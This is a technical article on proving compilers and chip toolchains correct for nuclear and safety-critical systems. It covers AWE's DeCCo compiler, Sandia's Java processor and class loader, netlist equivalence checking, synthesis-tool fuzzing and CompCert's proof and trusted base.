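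The team also found a flaw before completing any proof, while writing down what they would have to prove about functions. If a program called a function in the middle of a calculation, the function could overwrite a value saved on the stack. To compute y + f(z), for example, the processor has to save y while it runs f, and the code for f might store its own intermediate results in the same memory. The final compiler works out in advance how much of the stack may already be in use when each function runs. It goes through the functions in calling order, which again requires that no function calls itself.

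By 1998, the team had never found a bug while carrying out a proof. Stepney suggests that knowing a proof was coming made the people writing the specification more critical of their own work. But Stepney and Nabney say that some later changes to the compiler's specification corrected "errors shown up by proof work".

### From Z to a working compiler

The proofs apply to the templates in Z, which a computer cannot run. To make a working compiler, Logica's programmers rewrote the templates by hand in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The simplified assignment template becomes:

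```prolog
compile(assign(Name,Expr),Env,
        [InstrList,store(Name,Env)]) :-
    compile(Expr,Env,InstrList).
```

The Prolog rule, like the Z version, translates an assignment into the code for the expression followed by a store. Logica chose Prolog because its rules could match the Z closely.

Even so, small mistakes in this rewriting were the project's main source of problems. According to Stepney, these mistakes usually made the Prolog program fail, so Logica's own tests caught them. A mistake that left the program running would have been more dangerous. For example, the Asp instruction `bstd` stores one byte and `abstd` stores two, so a programmer who confused them could produce a compiler whose output overwrites a neighboring variable. The proof would not reveal this, because the template in Z would still be correct.

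In 1998 Logica was looking for a way to automate the rewriting of Z in Prolog, but the final compiler still depended on people following written guidelines. *The DeCCo project papers VI* (Stepney, 2003) sets these out. Some differences between the two languages are easy to overlook. For instance, a Z specification can declare that a number is never negative, but Prolog has no such declarations, so the programmer has to add the condition separately.

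AWE also lacked some of the protections that the US manual recommends. The manual favors mature tools, because other users may already have found and reported many of their bugs, but DeCCo was written for a single customer. Stepney argues that wide use protects only the parts of a compiler that people use. Automatically generated programs can exercise parts that handwritten code rarely reaches, and AWE generated some of its Pasp code from formal specifications. AWE also could not buy the compiler without revealing its use, because Logica knew what the processor was for.

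### Proofs by hand and by machine

People wrote and checked the proofs for Pasp by hand, and mistakes remain in the published version. One lemma in the division proof applies when the divisor's leading byte is at least 128, but the last line of its proof reads "at most 128". The steps before that line support "at least", so the mistake is harmless, but a proof checker would have rejected it.

Stringer-Calvert, Stepney and Wand (1997), in *Using PVS to Prove a Z Refinement*, redid an earlier proof in PVS, a system for writing specifications and checking proofs by computer. They used the small compiler from Stepney's 1993 book, which translates a much simpler language than Pasp. One weakness of the original proof was that Z's type system doesn't prevent authors from applying a partial function to an input for which it has no value. The function ρ, for example, gives no location for a variable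 that the program never declared, but the type checker would still accept ρ(x) for such a variable. In PVS every function must have a value for every input of its type, so an author has to deal with these cases explicitly.

The new proof exposed a few hidden assumptions and some loose reasoning, but all the theorems were true. This is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't verify the much longer proofs for Pasp. Unlike CompCert's machine-checked proof, those depend on human readers to check them.

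Stepney's published proofs go through operators, expressions and the main statements in detail, but treat whole programs more briefly. For a program made of several modules, the compiler and linker together must satisfy

M[flatten(m1, …, mn)] = A[link(O[m1], …, O[mn])].

Here "flatten" merges the source modules into one program, and "link" joins the compiled modules. The linked program keeps each module's code together, while the flattened one puts the variable declarations of all the modules first, then all their procedures and functions. The proof therefore has to show that rearranging the linked code doesn't change its meaning, a step Stepney only outlines. The published proofs also leave out the "hexer", the tool that replaces labels in the linked program with numerical addresses.

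The proof does not cover timing either. Pasp has a "skip" statement, which the compiler translates into an instruction that does nothing, so programmers can use several in a row to create a delay. In the proof, "skip" has no effect, so a compiler that left it out would satisfy the same definition, even though the program would run faster than its author intended.

The chip is also part of the trusted base, because the proof assumes that it carries out each instruction as the Z specification of Asp describes. An error in the circuit could make correctly compiled code give the wrong result.

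## The Sandia Secure Processor and checks that a chip matches its design

Sandia National Laboratories develops the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Like AWE, it designed its own processor, but it used ordinary commercial Java compilers rather than commissioning a proved one. Sandia designed the chip to run the Java compilers' output directly.

A Java compiler translates source code into bytecode, the instructions of an abstract computer called the Java virtual machine. Most computers need another program to run bytecode, which either interprets it or translates it into the computer's own instructions, often with a just-in-time compiler. The Sandia Secure Processor (SSP) implements the virtual machine in hardware, so it runs bytecode directly.

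*Labs develops its first custom processor, the Sandia Secure Processor*, an undated article in the laboratory's newspaper, Sandia LabNews, describes the plans for the chip. Sandia planned to use it first in weapon use control, as a component of a permissive action link, the coded lock that keeps unauthorized people from using a weapon. The design needed about 40,000 logic elements and could run at 50 MHz. The equivalent of three full-time employees had developed it over three years. Sandia planned to manufacture a radiation-hardened version in its own microelectronics plant.

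Greg Wickstrom, who worked in the department responsible for the project, said the team wanted a language that "protects programmers from themselves". Even a verified C compiler guarantees nothing about a program that reads past the end of an array. Java requires the machine to detect such a read and treat it as an error. Programmers can still make mistakes in Java, but fewer of those mistakes leave the program's behavior undefined.

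The SSP supports only part of the language. According to Roach and Fraij's *Verifying Transformation Rules of the HATS High-Assurance Transformation System*, the missing features include multiple threads, exception handling, floating-point arithmetic, the standard libraries and garbage collection, which automatically recovers unused memory.

### From class files to a memory image

An ordinary Java virtual machine can start a program before all of its code has arrived and fetch the rest when needed, even over the internet. Roach and Fraij consider this a great risk in an embedded system. For the SSP, a program called the class loader combines the compiler's class files, one for each class, into an image in advance, and engineers store that image in read-only memory. The same instructions are therefore at the same addresses after every restart, as the US Air Force manual requires of nuclear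 software.

The loader's main job is to replace names with numbers. Class files refer to fields (variables) and methods (functions) by name, but the processor needs their memory locations. *An Abstract Class Loader for the SSP and its Implementation in TL* (Wickstrom, Winter and colleagues, 2004) divides the core of this job into five steps.

The loader begins with index resolution. Bytecode refers to a field by its index in a table called the constant pool, and entries in this table can point to other entries:

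| Index | Kind of entry | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | field | 2, 3 |
| 2 | class | 4 |
| 3 | name and type | 5, 6 |
| 4 | text | B |
| 5 | text | y |
| 6 | text | I |

The loader finds the meaning of index 1 by following the pointers until only text remains. Entry 1 points to entries 2 and 3. Entry 2 leads to entry 4, which contains the text B, and entry 3 leads to entries 5 and 6, which contain y and I. Index 1 therefore stands for y, an integer (I) field of class B.

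The remaining steps assign and distribute the numbers. The following two classes are adapted from examples by Wickstrom and colleagues:

```java
class B { int x, b2;  int foo() {...}  int g1() {...} }
class C extends B { int c1, x, c3;  int foo() {...}  int g2() {...} }
```

Class C inherits everything in B, adds fields and a method, and replaces foo with its own version.

Some fields are static, which means that they belong to a class as a whole and exist only once. The loader gives each of these a fixed address. The fields above exist once per object, and the program creates objects while it runs, so the loader cannot know their addresses. Instead, it gives each field an offset, its distance in bytes from the start of the object. In an object of class C, the offsets are:

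| Field | x (from B) | b2 | c1 | x (from C) | c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

Next, the loader builds a method table for each class, with the location of each method's code. In the tables for both B and C, foo is at offset 0 and g1 is at offset 8. C's table also has g2 at offset 16. When a program calls foo on an object, the processor looks at offset 0 in the table of that object's class. It therefore runs C's version for an object of class C, even if the programmer who wrote the call knew only about B. Finally, the loader copies the addresses and offsets into every class file that refers to them.

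Wickstrom and colleagues define a correct result by a list of properties. One of them, Unique-Offset, forbids two fields of the same object to share an offset. Another, Consistent-Offset, requires an inherited field to keep its offset in every class that inherits it. Code written for B reads b2 at offset 4, and Java allows a program to give that code an object of class C. If the loader had put C's own fields c1, x and c3 at offsets 0, 4 and 8, and B's fields after them, every offset would still be unique, but the code would read x instead of b2. A further property prevents overlaps, since two four-byte integers at offsets 0 and 2 would satisfy Unique-Offset but share two bytes.

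More than one result can satisfy the list. For example, B's fields x and b2 could swap places, as long as they did so in both classes.

Wickstrom and colleagues' report illustrates the last step with an example that contains an error of the kind these properties exclude. The example gives field x of class C the offset 0, but C's constant pool lists x at 4, the offset of another field, y. This is presumably a misprint. In a real ROM image, the same error would make C's code overwrite y whenever it should change x, and a review of the Java source would not reveal it.

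### How far the loader's proof got

The researchers wrote the core of the loader as a set of rewrite rules, each of which replaces one pattern in a class file with another. They hoped to prove with ACL2, a theorem prover, that the rules preserve a program's meaning. Roach and Fraij did this for a simplified version of index resolution, in which the constant pool looks like this:

| Index | Contents |
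|---|---|
| 1 | "Hello" |
| 2 | "World" |
| 3 | pointer to 2 |
| 4 | pointer to 3 |

The rules replace a pointer with the contents of the entry it points to. One pass turns entry 3 into "World" and entry 4 into a pointer to 2. A second pass turns entry 4 into "World" as well. Write resolve(T) for the table that results from repeating such passes on a table T until no pointers are left, and follow(n, T) for the text at the end of the chain of pointers that starts at index n. Roach and Fraij proved that

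follow(n, resolve(T)) = follow(n, T)

for every index n and every well-formed table T.

They also had to prove that the passes end. They gave text a weight of 0 and each pointer a weight one higher than the index it points to. In the example, the total weight starts at 3 + 4 = 7, then falls to 3 after one pass and 0 after two. Every pass that changes the table lowers the total, which cannot fall below zero, so the loader must eventually stop. The two proofs together needed 39 lemmas.

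A real constant pool is more complicated than the model, in which an entry can contain only one pointer, and that pointer must lead to an earlier entry. The six-line table in the previous subsection breaks both rules, because entry 1 contains two pointers to later entries. Roach and Fraij planned to remove these restrictions. Their proof also takes for granted the parser that reads the class files, and it leaves out the steps that assign addresses, offsets and method tables. Wickstrom and colleagues describe the ACL2 work as "only the initial steps".

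The commercial Java compiler is part of the trusted base too. *Java Source Code Analysis for Library Migration to Embedded Systems* (Winter, McCoy and colleagues, 2015) gives a six-line program that made one version of the standard compiler overflow its stack. Engineers would notice a crash like that, but a miscompilation would go into the ROM image, and even a correct class loader would preserve it.

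### What Sandia built later

Public sources don't show whether the SSP ever entered service. *Monarch* (Winter, Guerrero and colleagues, 2011) describes a hardware version of the Java virtual machine that Sandia was still designing. By 2015 Sandia had a Java processor called SCore, which according to Winter and colleagues existed as a hardware description ready for synthesis. SCore is probably a later version of the SSP, since Winter worked on the software for both and both use a loader that turns class files into a ROM image. No public source appears to place SCore in a fielded weapon either.

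Winter and colleagues write that Sandia did not simply buy a processor because reviewers need unlimited access to the source and design of all the hardware and software, so that they can look for back doors and exploitable errors. Manufacturers charge a great deal for such access, if they grant it at all, and Sandia would then have to train people to understand the manufacturer's design. Blind buying, which the Air Force manual suggests for compilers, would not give reviewers anything more to inspect.

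In the talk *Oses for High Consequence Applications; Might SeL4 benefit Nuclear Weapons?*, Evans (2022) describes Sandia's control systems as mostly simple, "like a dishwasher", but with many complex safety and security requirements. Their processors run at 5 to 10 MHz, or up to 50 MHz if necessary, and have about 100k of storage for boot images, presumably meaning kilobytes. Sandia makes the processor, the peripherals and the chips itself and writes custom firmware for them.

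The processors have no memory management unit, the hardware that keeps programs out of each other's memory, because the chip has no room for one and it would make memory access times harder to predict. Evans therefore concluded that these systems could not use the full version of seL4, an operating system kernel whose correctness proof extends to its binary. Evans suggested putting all programs in one shared memory and proving that none of them touches another's part. Such a proof holds only if the processor works normally, but a particle that strikes a memory address line could send a write to the wrong place, so Evans also considered simple hardware barriers between regions of memory.

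### Equivalence checking on a small circuit

A laboratory that designs its own processor still depends on a synthesis tool to turn the hardware description into gates. Michnovicz (2016) reports in *Formal Verification of Digial ASICs* that Sandia's engineers use commercial tools to prove that the descriptions of custom chips meet safety requirements. The proofs exposed errors in rare cases that conventional verification had missed.

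Some of this work remains informal. In Michnovicz's example, a chip displays a temperature, and no command except "stop temperature display" may affect the temperature subsystem. The tools cannot express "affect", so engineers have to break the requirement into many statements about individual registers, prove those, and argue in prose that together they imply the original requirement.

Such proofs are also about the description, whereas the factory builds the netlist. The Air Force manual requires reviewers to show that a chip matches its source, and equivalence checking is the usual way to do this for the netlist. It can be worked through on a one-bit memory:

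```verilog
always @(posedge clk) if (en) q <= d;
```

At each tick of the clock, the register q takes the value of d if en is 1 and otherwise keeps its old value. A correct netlist might compute the next value of q as

(en AND d) OR ((NOT en) AND q).

Suppose that a faulty synthesis tool leaves out "NOT en" and produces (en AND d) OR q. The check then goes as follows:

1. Match the register q in the description with the corresponding flip-flop in the netlist.
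2. Treat the present value of q as an extra input and its next value as an output. What remains of each circuit has no memory.
3. Feed the same values of en, d and q into both circuits and join their outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.
4. Ask a SAT solver for inputs that make the XOR gate give 1. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or establishes that there are none.

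For the faulty netlist, the solver finds en = 1, d = 0 and q = 1. With these values, the description changes the register to 0, but the netlist keeps it at 1. The correct netlist has no such input. If the two registers start with the same value, they therefore still match after one tick, and by the same reasoning after any number of ticks, so the solver only needs to check a single clock cycle.

This circuit has only eight combinations of inputs, so an engineer could try them all. Larger circuits have far too many to try, but a solver can rule out large groups of combinations at once, which simulation cannot do. Sandia National Laboratories (2011) presented a design flow that simulates both the description and the final netlist, but a simulation that did not include replacing a 1 with a 0 would have missed this error.

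Equivalence checking is a form of translation validation, and like other validators it can reject a correct translation. For example, if two registers always have opposite values, a synthesis tool may simplify the gates based on that fact. The solver could then report a difference for a state in which both registers are 1. That state never occurs, but the check can't succeed until someone proves this.

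### When the registers move

The check is easiest if synthesis does not change the registers. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Your FPGA Synthesis Flow Requires Verification* says that traditional tools for custom chips leave them unchanged, and that equivalence checkers helped logic synthesis become mainstream.

Retiming, an optimization that moves registers past gates, spoils the match. Suppose that a description computes a AND b and stores the result in a register r. If the signals arrive too late for the AND gate to finish before the tick, a tool can store a and b in two registers, ra and rb, and compute the AND afterwards. The output is the same at every tick, but no register in the netlist corresponds to r. The checker has to establish the relation

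r = ra AND rb

instead. Each tick preserves it, because r becomes a AND b while ra and rb become a and b. It must also be true at the start, so the check should fail if r starts at 0 and both ra and rb start at 1. In a design with thousands of registers, finding all the necessary relations can be much harder than proving them.

FPGA tools rearrange registers more freely, because they have to fit a design into logic that is already on the chip. They may merge or copy registers, or move them into built-in memory and arithmetic blocks. Placement and routing can then change the netlist again. Siemens' *The Many Flavors of Equivalence Checking* passes on advice from FPGA companies to check heavily optimized designs in six stages, from the description to the retimed netlist. Equivalence is transitive, so if all six checks succeed, the retimed netlist is equivalent to the description. A failed check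 shows which stage introduced the defect. Siemens sells a tool for this purpose, so it stands to benefit from the advice.

These checks do not cover the bitstream, the programming file that engineers load into the FPGA. According to *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2024), the tools that produce the bitstream are typically proprietary, and their users cannot easily determine whether it matches the source. The paper's method therefore uses other tools to convert the bitstream back into a netlist, which a commercial equivalence checker can compare with the original design. To make this possible, the method synthesizes or places parts of the design in advance.

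### Checking the data sent to the factory

For custom chips, Sandia tried a similar check on the mask data, the geometric patterns from which a factory makes the chip. Engineers normally check the design description against the synthesized netlist, that netlist against the netlist produced by placement and routing, and the final netlist against the layout. The equivalence checker gets a file of "hints" about which registers correspond and what the synthesis tool optimized.

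In 2015 Mannos, Michnovicz and colleagues proposed, in *Assured Trust Through RTL to GDS Formal Equivalence*, that a separate team extract a netlist from the mask data and compare it directly with the description. Any unauthorized change made between the two should then appear as a difference. But the extracted netlist has no names, so the checker has to match the registers by their connections and behavior. The separate team can help by doing its own synthesis of the description and giving the checker the result as a guide.

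Mannos and colleagues tried three commercial checkers on four designs:

| Design | Registers | Tool A | Tool B | OneSpin EC-ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research test chip | 3,087 | succeeded | failed | succeeded |
| Academic design | 547 | failed | failed | succeeded |
| Commercial processor | 2,325 | failed | failed | succeeded with help |
| Production chip | 8,627 | failed | not tried | succeeded after three rounds |

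Only the test chip's netlist came from real mask data. For the other three, the researchers disguised an existing netlist to imitate an extracted one. The commercial processor needed the netlist from placement and routing as a guide, which makes that check less independent of the people who built the chip. Still, the production chip had the most registers and passed without a guide, so the method was practical in 2015 for at least some chips of that size. A failed attempt usually meant that the tool could not match the registers, not that the design was wrong.

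### Bugs in FPGA synthesis tools

Researchers have measured how often synthesis tools go wrong by generating large numbers of test programs, much as Yang and colleagues did to test C compilers. Herklotz and Wickerson did this for FPGA tools in 2020 with Verismith, a program that writes random but valid Verilog. *Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Verismith found 11 bugs in two years and used about 16,000 hours of processor time, or roughly 1,450 hours per bug.

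Later methods found bugs faster, partly by testing pairs of designs that should behave identically. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) simulate a design to find logic that never affects its output, such as an `if (0)` branch. They delete that logic or insert more, including fragments of older designs with loops and nested conditions. Then they synthesize the original and changed designs, and any mismatch between the outputs points to a bug in the synthesis tool.

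In five months they reported 15 bugs in recent versions of the open-source tool Yosys and the commercial tools Vivado and Quartus. The developers confirmed nine as new. Zeng and colleagues found 18 bugs in three months, 10 of them previously unknown, using a related method that favors the kinds of change that have already exposed bugs.

These figures do not measure how often the tools turn an ordinary design into a faulty circuit, because the test programs are deliberately strange and the totals depend on how long the researchers searched. Zeng and colleagues also treat failed synthesis and unexpected differences in circuit size as signs of a bug, so some of their 18 bugs may not have produced a faulty circuit. But researchers keep finding new bugs in widely used tools, which is a good reason to check each netlist. Both groups say that engineers tend to blame such failures on their own design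 or on the hardware, so some of these bugs probably go unreported.

### Synthesis tools with a proof

A verified synthesis tool would remove the need to check each netlist. Two research tools from 2021 cover different parts of the path from design to chip.

Andreas Lööw's Lutsig translates Verilog into a netlist for certain FPGAs. Its proof, checked by the HOL4 proof assistant, lets an engineer prove a property of the Verilog and carry it over to the netlist. Lutsig accepts only a subset of Verilog, and the FPGA maker's unproved tools must still place and route the netlist and write the bitstream. The proof also treats time as a series of clock ticks, so it cannot show that the signals in the finished chip settle before the next tick.

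Vericert, by Herklotz, Wickerson and two colleagues, starts further from the hardware, translating C programs into Verilog. It reuses part of CompCert and adds a new proof in the Coq proof assistant. It does not support recursion, because it copies each function's code to wherever the function is called. In its developers' tests, the circuits were about as large as those from an unverified optimizing tool but ran about a tenth as fast, or about half as fast if the program contained no division.

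Vericert's output still has to go through logic synthesis, where the bugs described above occur. Lutsig could in principle do that step, but it may not accept everything Vericert produces, and the two tools' proofs rely on separate formal definitions of Verilog in different proof assistants. Joining the proofs would require showing formally that the definitions agree on the Verilog passed between the tools.

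## CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof

CompCert compiles almost all of C into optimized code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors, and a computer checks its proof. DeCCo's proofs covered only a small language for a single chip, and people checked them by hand. CompCert came out of research that Xavier Leroy led at Inria, France's national research institute for computing, and had its first public release in 2008. The German company AbsInt has sold the compiler since 2015.

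### What the theorem guarantees

According to the theorem in *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016), if the compiler translates a source program S into code C without reporting an error, then each observable behavior of C either is one that S allows or improves on an allowed behavior by replacing undefined behavior with more defined behavior.

A program has undefined behavior if it does something the C standard gives no meaning to, such as dividing by zero. If S never does this, there is nothing to improve, and the theorem is the semantic preservation property from the first section.

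If S has undefined behavior, the theorem guarantees very little. For example, a program might reserve an array with two elements, t[0] and t[1], and then write to t[2]. The theorem allows the compiled code to overwrite unused memory and finish normally, or to overwrite the function's return address, so that the processor jumps somewhere unpredictable. It also allows CompCert to delete the write if the program never reads the array.

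The word "allows" is there because C lets the compiler choose the order of evaluation. If f prints "f" and g prints "g", a program that computes f() + g() may print "fg" or "gf". CompCert calls g first, so its compiled code always prints "gf".

The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the example of a function with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables, which no 32-bit processor could run.

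### Proving one pass correct

CompCert translates a program in 15 passes, with 8 intermediate languages between C and assembly. One of these passes, constant propagation, replaces calculations with their results if the compiler can work them out in advance. For example, it might turn the program on the left into the one on the right:

| Line | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 6 | x = 6 |
| 2 | y = x * 7 | y = 42 |
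| 3 | print y | print y |

The proof compares the two programs one step at a time. The state of a program consists of its current line and the contents of its variables and memory. A step leads from one state to the next and may produce an observable event, such as printing. For constant propagation, a state of the old program matches a state of the new one if

- both programs are at the same line,
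- their variables and memory have the same contents, and
- everything the compiler's analysis found out about that line is true, such as "x is 6" at line 2.

The proof must first show that the starting states match. It must then show that whenever two states match and the old program takes a step, the new program can take a step that produces the same event and leads to matching states again. At line 2, the old program multiplies x by 7. Because the states match, x is 6, so the old program stores 42, as the new program does. At line 3, both print 42. This kind of argument is called a simulation. The real proof covers every possible program, so it must also show that every fact the analysis produces is true.

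Yang and colleagues found a bug in GCC. A short loop should have left 11 in the variable y, but the compiled program left 8. GCC had moved a calculation out of the loop and then relied on a fact about y that the move had made false. A simulation proof would have exposed the bug, because its third condition would have failed at that point.

Some passes delete instructions, so the old program sometimes takes a step that the new one doesn't. One unmatched step is harmless, but if an endless run of them were possible, a program that never stops would match one that has already stopped. The proof rules this out with a number that falls at every unmatched step and cannot fall below zero, much like the weights in the proof about Sandia's class loader.

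A simulation shows that the new program can do whatever the old one does, but the theorem requires the reverse, that the new program does only what the old one can do. This follows because assembly code has only one behavior for given inputs, so if it can behave as the source does, it must.

Simulations for successive passes also combine into one. Suppose a first pass turns program P into Q and a second turns Q into R. A state of P matches a state of R if some state of Q matches both. Each step of P then has matching steps in Q, and each of those has matching steps in R, so the two passes together also form a simulation. The same argument extends to all 15 passes. Developers who add an optimization therefore have to prove only the new pass correct.

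Since 2013, CompCert has used an unproved routine for register allocation, the step that decides which values the processor keeps in its few registers. A proved checker accepts or rejects each allocation the routine proposes. Checking an algorithm's output in this way, instead of proving the algorithm itself, is called translation validation.

### Why floating-point sums keep their order

CompCert's proof has covered floating-point arithmetic since 2012. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that CompCert's definition of C gives every basic operation the result the IEEE 754 standard prescribes, rounded to the nearest number the format can hold. If constant propagation computes a sum at compile time, it has to get the same rounded result as the running program would.

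This is why CompCert may not regroup sums. In C, a + b + c means (a + b) + c. To prove such a pass correct, CompCert's developers would have to show that both groupings always give the same result, but the 2^24 example in the first section shows that they don't.

Fused multiply-add, a processor instruction that computes a × b + c, causes a similar problem because it rounds once instead of twice. In single precision, 4097 × 4097 − 16,785,408 gives 0 with separate multiply and subtract operations and 1 with the fused instruction. C compilers may replace the separate operations with the fused instruction automatically, but CompCert uses it only if the programmer asks for it.

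All this assumes that nothing changes the processor's rounding mode while the program runs. A neural network translated into C and compiled with CompCert would add its terms in the order given in the C code, so it would not run faster from regrouping them, as it can with other compilers.

### Testing compilers with random programs

The best independent evidence about CompCert comes from Yang and colleagues, who looked for bugs in 11 C compilers over three years. They wrote a tool called Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it as follows:

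1. Csmith writes a program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program, or one compiler does so with different settings.
3. A script runs the binaries and compares the checksums. If they differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority usually shows which.

This works only if each program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 more cases in which the compiler may choose among several results. Csmith therefore analyzes code as it generates it and discards any piece that might be unsafe. It also adds runtime checks, for example around additions that could overflow.

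The researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs:

| Compiler | Crashes | Wrong code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | 50 | 29 | 79 |
| LLVM | 136 | 66 | 202 |
| All others | – | – | about 44 |

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Eleven of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimization turned off.

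At first, CompCert also miscompiled some programs. It compiled the line `return -1 <= (1 && x);` to return 0, but the function should return 1, because the expression in brackets is always 0 or 1 and -1 is less than both. As in Ubuntu's compiler, the error involved signed and unsigned numbers. Yang and colleagues found six bugs of this kind, all in the part of the compiler that processes the source before the stages covered by the proof. In response, CompCert's developers extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

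Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced invalid instructions, which the assembler rejected.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in the passes that optimize the program, although most of GCC's bugs were in the corresponding part. After the fixes, they tested the early 2011 version of CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding another miscompilation. This is strong evidence that CompCert correctly compiles the kind of code Csmith generates. But Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, recursion or function pointers, so the experiment provides little evidence about how CompCert handles those.

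### Errors outside the proof

About 90% of CompCert's algorithms have a proof, according to CompCert's manual. The rest belongs to the trusted base, along with the tools and definitions on which the proof relies:

| Trusted part | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Formal definition of C | It could differ from the C standard or from what programmers expect |
| Preprocessor and part of the front end | They could change the program before the proof begins |
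| Formal definition of each processor's instructions | It could omit an effect of an instruction |
| Expansion and printing of assembly code | CompCert could print the wrong instruction |
| Assembler and linker | They could encode an instruction wrongly or use a wrong address |
| Proof checker, and the tools that build CompCert | They could accept a false proof or build a faulty compiler |
| Libraries and the processor | They could behave differently from their descriptions |

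Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed the known bugs in CompCert and two research versions of it. None was in a proved part, and most were in the steps that expand and print assembly code. One bug made the compiler print the arguments of some fused multiply-add instructions in the wrong order. Another made it silently produce wrong code for copying blocks of memory on four types of processor.

The front end also had errors. In one test program, a line declares a new four-byte array t and then a second array of the same size as t. CompCert took the size from an earlier, three-byte t and made the second array one byte too short.

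A wrong processor definition can be harder to notice. The definitions for several processors omitted the fact that certain instructions overwrite certain registers. These omissions were harmless because CompCert never kept anything important in those registers at the time. But a developer could have added an optimization that kept important values there and proved it correct, and the compiler could still have produced wrong code.

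CompCert's release notes since 2022 mention only minor bug fixes, including some in the unproved front end.

The proof checker, Rocq (formerly called Coq), has had about one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers could exploit one by accident without noticing. The developers write most of the compiler in Rocq's own language, and a tool converts it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. The tool automates the step that Logica's programmers did by hand in Prolog, and most of DeCCo's mistakes occurred in that step. But users have to trust the conversion tool and the OCaml compiler.

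The definition of C matters most to people who have already proved something about their source code. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an objection from Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4. The seL4 proofs use a different logic from CompCert's, and Heiser could not be certain that both make the same assumptions about C. If they don't, the two proofs can't be combined into one that covers the compiled code.

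AbsInt's tool Valex checks the last part of compilation, from CompCert's internal list of assembly instructions to the finished executable. It disassembles each compiled function and compares the instructions and their arguments with that list. It also checks the size and initial value of each variable, and whether every name refers to the same address throughout. An assembler or linker error should therefore show up as a mismatch. Valex cannot detect errors that CompCert made earlier, since the list would contain them too. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* says the tool supports only PowerPC executables built with one of two specified sets of assembler and linker.

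### Emergency generators and aircraft

MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, builds diesel generators that supply electricity to nuclear power plants if the grid fails. According to AbsInt's *User story*, MTU qualified CompCert for the engines' control software in November 2017, under category A of IEC 60880, an international standard for nuclear plant software.

In *CompCert*, Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) describe how MTU divided the task. A test suite covered the preprocessor, the proof covered compilation, and Valex covered the assembler and linker. MTU also ran a general suite of compiler tests, because the proof omits part of the front end. Floating point mattered little because the control software uses integers almost exclusively.

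MTU had to change the C source in only one place. But CompCert did not accept the old compiler's notation for interrupt routines, the code that runs when a timer or device signals the processor. Engineers wrote the necessary instructions in assembly language instead, and CompCert's proof does not cover those instructions.

With CompCert, the calculated worst-case load on the processor fell by 28% and the worst-case use of stack memory by about 40%. The comparison overstates CompCert's advantage, because MTU had run the old compiler with optimization turned off to reduce the risk of compiler errors. Still, CompCert's proof allowed MTU to turn optimization on.

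In early 2026, CompCert also qualified for use with a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional airliners. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reproduces AbsInt's announcement, which describes this as the first time developers could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler under the main standard for avionics software. Developers who formally verify their source code may now skip some tests of the object code.

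### Framatome's reactor protection system

The French company Framatome makes TELEPERM XS, a family of control systems that can shut down a nuclear reactor. Framatome's engineers draw diagrams in which lines connect ready-made blocks, such as adders and switches. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how these diagrams become machine code.

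In Framatome's toolchain, a generator first translates each diagram into C. A verifier that shares no code with the generator then checks that the C program has the same blocks and connections, and that it calls each block after the blocks that feed it. Blocks that do not depend on each other may run in either order. CompCert compiles the C code for an ARM processor only after this check succeeds. The toolchain uses translation validation for the generated C and a verified compiler to produce the ARM code.

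The generated code often contains thousands of consecutive assignments that each copy a few bytes. Kreckel and Bérard report in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* that CompCert's code for this pattern was about twice as large and twice as slow as GCC's. CompCert treated each copy as a single operation that its optimizations could not improve, and unproved code expanded it at the end.

Berard and Kreckel describe a remedy, with its own proof, in which the compiler merges copies of neighboring data and moves the data in the largest pieces possible. For example, it can merge a 4-byte copy with a 5-byte copy and move the result as two 4-byte words and a single byte. An unproved routine selects which copies to merge, and a proved checker must accept the selection.

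In a test on 82 processors with the specification of a real system, the functions that distribute input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Sorting the variables so that more copies were next to each other made them another 1.16 times as fast, or 1.90 times as fast in total, which is about the speed of GCC's code. The new method also shrinks the trusted base by replacing the most complicated part of the unproved copying code with much simpler code. Framatome has used CompCert since version 4.5 of its platform but had not yet added these improvements to the product when the paper appeared in September 2026.

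No public source appears to document the use of CompCert in weapon code. AbsInt's list of users includes MTU, Airbus, a university institute that develops flight control software and a research project on a terrain warning system for aircraft. The list is weak evidence for or against use in weapons, because the Airbus projects are undisclosed and an American weapon developer who followed the advice on blind buying would not tell AbsInt what the compiler was for.

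### Cost, speed and undefined behavior

By 2016, CompCert's proof had taken six person-years and about 100,000 lines of Rocq. Yang and colleagues point out that few compiler developers have the skills to extend it. That explains why CompCert has fewer optimizations than GCC, but its users don't have to repeat the proof. An unproved compiler also creates work in a critical project. MTU had to evaluate each new bug found in its old compiler and sometimes change its own code to avoid the bug. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says that switching to CompCert reduced MTU's development time and costs, but it gives no figures.

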